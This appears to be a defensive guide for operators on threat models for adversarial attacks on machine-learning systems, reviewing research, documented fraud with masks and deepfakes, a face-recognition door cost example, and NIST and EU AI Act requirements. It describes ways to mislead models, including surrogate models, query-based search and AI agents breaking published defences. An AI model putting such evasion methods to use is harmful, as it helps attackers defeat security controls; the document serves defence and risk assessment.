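An operator should assume that attackers will use the easiest method that works. In documented cases, this has usually been a simple trick, such as cropping a picture or wearing a wig, rather than a computed change to the input. But the more technical methods are getting easier to use, so an operator who had good reason to ignore them a few years ago may need to reconsider.

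A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources they have. For each part, the table compares a common assumption from older research or practice with one that fits the current evidence better.

| Part | Older assumption | Assumption that current evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A wrong label from the model | A result from the whole system, with or without a wrong label |
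| Knowledge | Secret weights keep most attackers out | Open surrogates are enough for some attacks, such as changing how a model describes a picture |
| What the attacker can change | A given input, by an amount too small to notice | Anything that still serves the purpose, including which input to use |
| Cost | Queries and an expert's time | All time and money, with AI agents doing some of the expert's work, shared among all the products the input works on |

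### What the attacker wants

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that papers on defences had mostly studied abstract games unrelated to any specific security problem. Their best-known example is the altered stop sign. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car's designers have to handle missing signs anyway.

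Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, point out that someone with enough access to a hospital's systems to alter a patient's scan unnoticed could more easily change the medical record. A more robust model doesn't help if the attacker can reach the same goal more easily without fooling the model. The argument is weaker for an online service that acts on uploaded pictures, because the picture may be the only thing an attacker can change.

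### What the attacker can change

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by the inputs they can use:

- Some can only make a change that nobody could detect, to an input they didn't choose.
- Some can change a given input as much as they like if its content survives. A pirate who streams a boxing match can crop the picture or add a wide border, and the viewers won't mind.
- Some can use any input that doesn't look suspicious. A person banned from a building can wear any disguise that the guards take for a real face.
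- Some can use any input that carries a certain content, such as an advertisement in spam or working code in malware.
- Some have no restriction, such as a thief alone with a stolen phone that unlocks by face recognition.

Most research on defences assumed something close to the first case. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product that an attacker could only attack in that way and found no convincing example. An undetectable change can help an attacker keep using an attack for longer, but an attacker who can't make one can usually make a larger change or start from another input. An operator who has tested a model only against pixel changes of up to 8/255 therefore knows little about how it handles a cropped or re-filmed picture.

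### What the attacker knows

Raff and colleagues consider white-box attacks impractical against most companies, because an attacker who has stolen the weights and the data probably has easier ways to do harm. They cite a 2021 study in which attacks succeeded 100% of the time with full knowledge of the target and at most 33% of the time with imperfect knowledge. The 33% figure is too low for recent commercial multimodal models, which O-Attack misled 77% of the time on average without access to their weights. It may be too high for some physical products, since nearly all the published sign attacks failed on four commercial cars.

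Secrecy helps less the more closely a public model resembles the target. The operator can often judge this resemblance better than an attacker can. For example, if a product uses a public image encoder, attackers can download the encoder.

Attackers who search by querying the target also need feedback. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), co-written by people from security companies and Meta, describes Facebook's spam filter as an example of a system that gives little feedback. Each of its four layers combines machine learning with other methods. The first layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries, and few events reach the deep-learning models at the bottom. The verdict draws on several layers and is delayed, so a spammer may not know which message caused it, or even that a model was involved.

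The terms "white-box" and "black-box" are too vague for an operator's threat model. Apruzzese and colleagues quote papers that use "white-box" for attackers who have the training data and others that use it for attackers who don't. It is clearer to list what an attacker could get, such as the weights, the training data, the scores, the final labels or a copy of the product.

### What an attack costs

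Researchers usually measure the effort a black-box attack takes by counting its queries. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit. The third-placed team used 608 and was the first to submit. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of the field. A criminal might well prefer the faster attack, even though it used more queries.

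Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none of the cost measurements included people's work, which may be the largest cost. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, wrote that the expensive part for criminals is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious feature in common, rather than finding an adversarial example.

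AI agents can increasingly do this kind of software engineering. In one benchmark, agents broke more than a third of the published defences, at a cost of only a few dollars per defence. They could test their attacks freely, so the result is a better guide to the risk for products that attackers can buy than for a closely monitored service.

An attacker can also justify more effort by using the same input against several targets. Products built on the same model or image encoder are likely to make the same mistake on the same picture, and some altered pictures mislead models from different companies. An operator whose product isn't worth that effort may still face an input that someone made to attack a more valuable product.

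### What attackers have done in practice

The table lists tricks documented by Gilmer and colleagues, Raff and colleagues, Apruzzese and colleagues, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

| Target | What attackers did | Part played by software |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright filters | Cropped videos, re-filmed a screen, hid films in 360-degree videos | No search against the filter reported |
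| Spam filters | Put the advertisement into a picture made from scratch | No search against the filter reported |
| Malware detectors | Packed or encrypted the program, with randomised code to unpack it | Automatic disguise, not fitted to a particular model |
| A commercial phishing detector, 2022 | Cropped, masked or blurred images | No sign of optimisation |
| ID.me, a US identity-checking service, 2020 | Wore masks, showed pictures or videos of other people, used deepfakes | Deepfake software in some of over 80,000 attempts |
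| ID.me, a New Jersey case | Used wigs and fake driving licences in a $2.5 million benefit fraud, according to prosecutors | None reported |
| A government tax office in China | Used stolen photographs and deepfakes to approve invoices worth $77 million | Deepfake software |

Criminals thus already automate a good deal, but there is little sign that they search for inputs that mislead a particular model. Deepfake software comes closest to the trained generators described earlier because it also contains a trained network. But that network learns to make a convincing face, and nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone trained it against the system under attack. None of the cases involves a trained opponent or an attack written by an AI agent.

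The phishing case is the most direct evidence on whether attackers compute gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues first searched a public database of AI incidents and found none caused by adversarial examples. They then obtained web pages that a security company's detector had been unsure about. Their slides give a count of 9,000 for July 2022, while Vassilev and colleagues give 4,600. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. Vassilev and colleagues report that the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, which used old tricks such as blurring.

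That sample could easily have missed the best attacks, because it contained only pages on which the detector was uncertain. A skilled attacker aims for a confident wrong answer, and a page that produced one would never have reached the analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues say in their slides of whether real attackers compute gradients, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

Attackers can also automate their search without using gradients. Square Attack tries random changes and keeps the best, and *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that criminals could attack such a detector in the same way.

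The dated cases in the table are from 2022 or earlier, so they can't show whether criminals have since begun to use AI agents for this purpose. A more recent paper, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), covers systems that detect intruders on a network. It repeats an earlier statement by Apruzzese and colleagues that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade these systems, but it adds no new cases.

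Operators should therefore deal first with the tricks that take little effort. Raff and colleagues, whose lead author works for the security company CrowdStrike, expect that attacking the model itself will eventually become the easiest route as companies improve their ordinary security.

### Example: a door that opens for known faces

Suppose a company protects a laboratory with a camera that compares each visitor's face with photographs of 400 employees. The door unlocks if the face matches one of the photographs closely enough.

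Anyone at the door can hold up a photograph or a phone to the camera, or wear a mask or patterned glasses. Someone with access to the cable between the camera and the computer can replace the picture, so even faint changes to single pixels reach the model intact. Someone who can add photographs to the list of employees can get in without misleading the model.

The best surrogate would be another unit of the same product. If anyone can buy one, an attacker can test disguises on it at home for as long as they like. If sales are restricted, the attacker might download a public face-recognition model instead, but this is less reliable. Raff and colleagues describe a printed hat sticker that stopped one face-recognition model from working but was significantly less successful against other models. The company can ask its supplier who else can buy the unit and which public model, if any, it is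 based on.

The next step is to work out what an error costs. Raff and colleagues give a simple rule for when a robust model is worth having, ignoring the cost of training it. If a successful attack costs as much as an ordinary error, the two models break even when:

accuracy lost on ordinary inputs = share of inputs that are attacks × accuracy of the ordinary model

If the standard model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate, a loss of no more than 0.95 percentage points. The adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers in Bunzel's comparison lost 8.5 points on average. By this rule, they would be worth using only if about one input in ten were an attack. The rule favors robust models, because it assumes that they make no more errors under attack than on ordinary inputs.

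At the laboratory door, however, an intrusion costs far more than a wrongly refused employee. A better rule for this case is that a measure pays if:

attacks per year × share it stops × cost of an intrusion > extra refusals per year × cost of a refusal

Suppose the door handles 250,000 entries a year, each wrongly refused employee costs $5 of someone's time, and an intrusion costs $100,000. A more robust model that wrongly refuses employees an extra 2% of the time costs $25,000 a year. If it stops half of all attacks, it pays for itself when there is more than one attack every two years. The company could instead require a badge as well as a face. If employees forget their badges 1% of the time, this costs $12,500 a year. If it stops 90% of attacks, it pays for itself with about one attack every seven years. These figures are invented and leave out the price of the equipment, but a company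 can substitute its own.

Each way of getting past the camera calls for a different control, and each control leaves a gap:

| Way in | Control | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph or deepfake on a screen | Depth sensor | A mask has depth too |
| Patterned glasses or a sticker | Guard who insists on an uncovered face | Nobody is on duty at night |
| Realistic mask of an employee | Badge | The attacker has stolen one |
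| Picture replaced on the cable | Digital signature added inside the camera | Someone opens the camera |
| Repeated attempts at the door | Lockout and alarm after a few failures | The attacker has practised on another unit |

Two controls help most when they fail for different reasons. If the attacker misleads the camera half the time and independently gets hold of a badge 10% of the time, both happen 5% of the time. But a thief who steals an employee's bag may get a badge and a photograph of its owner together. Human review likewise adds little if a guard only glances at a green light. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that a guard could compare the visitor with the stored photograph the system has matched.

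Raff and colleagues also recommend checking a random sample of a model's decisions, which reveals how common attacks are. This works for spam, where attacks are frequent. At the laboratory door, checking 1% of entries would miss a single intrusion 99% of the time, so the company would do better to check all entries at unusual hours.

The operator can also limit the damage a single error can cause. If the door leads only to a corridor and the dangerous materials are behind a second lock, the loss from a misled camera is much less than $100,000. The door can also stay locked whenever two checks disagree, as long as people can still get out, whereas a car can't always brake safely.

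If the same camera has to keep out people on a banned list, an attacker only needs to look unlike their own stored photograph, rather than like a particular employee. If ten banned people try and each has a 20% chance of going unrecognised, the chance that at least one gets in is 89%, assuming their chances are independent. Badges don't help at a stadium or shop where everyone else can enter without one.

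### What official documents ask for

NIST AI 100-2, a voluntary guide by Vassilev and colleagues, classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The threat model used here combines those goals, capabilities and knowledge with cost, which an operator who follows the guide has to add. The guide recommends testing defences against strong adaptive attacks. It lists adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification (mathematical proof of how a network behaves) as the most promising defences, and describes the drawbacks of each. It doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, because that depends on the use.

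MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It sets no requirements, but operators can use it as a checklist of ways their systems could be attacked. The cases it lists aren't necessarily crimes. Vassilev and colleagues describe several entries, in which researchers evaded malware detectors and an email filter, as demonstrations that did not lead to attacks in the wild.

Raff and colleagues reviewed eight cases, mainly from ATLAS, and concluded that robust models help most when a data theft has already exposed the model, or when customers run the product themselves. In one case, researchers found text that Cylance's antivirus product associated with trusted files, and the product accepted malware with this text added. Raff and colleagues see hardly any alternative to a more robust model in this case, since anyone can buy the product and take it apart. By contrast, the researchers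 who got past Proofpoint's email filter had attacked only one part of it, and the other parts still worked.

In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act will legally require systems that the Act classes as high-risk to resist such attacks. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page names adversarial examples and requires measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks. It suggests backup or fail-safe plans as one way to make a system robust, but sets no minimum accuracy under attack. Suppliers must declare a system's accuracy in its instructions, but an ordinary accuracy figure doesn't measure performance under attack, so a buyer should ask for both figures. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and is intended to inform the technical standards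 that will accompany them.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them shortly before that date. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), one reason was that the standards were late. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as biometrics, critical infrastructure and law enforcement
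- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and lifts

The EU AI Act largely does not apply directly to cars, aircraft and trains. It leaves AI requirements to the laws for those sectors, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*. Machinery is also treated differently, according to Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*. This matters to a factory that uses a camera to inspect parts or stop a machine.

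The laboratory door uses biometrics, but the company would still have to check whether its use counts as high-risk. The Commission published draft guidelines on this in May 2026. Even if the door does count as high-risk, Legal 500 reports that a system already in use before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private company that installs the camera in 2026 and leaves the design alone may therefore never have to meet Article 15, even if the camera is easy to mislead.
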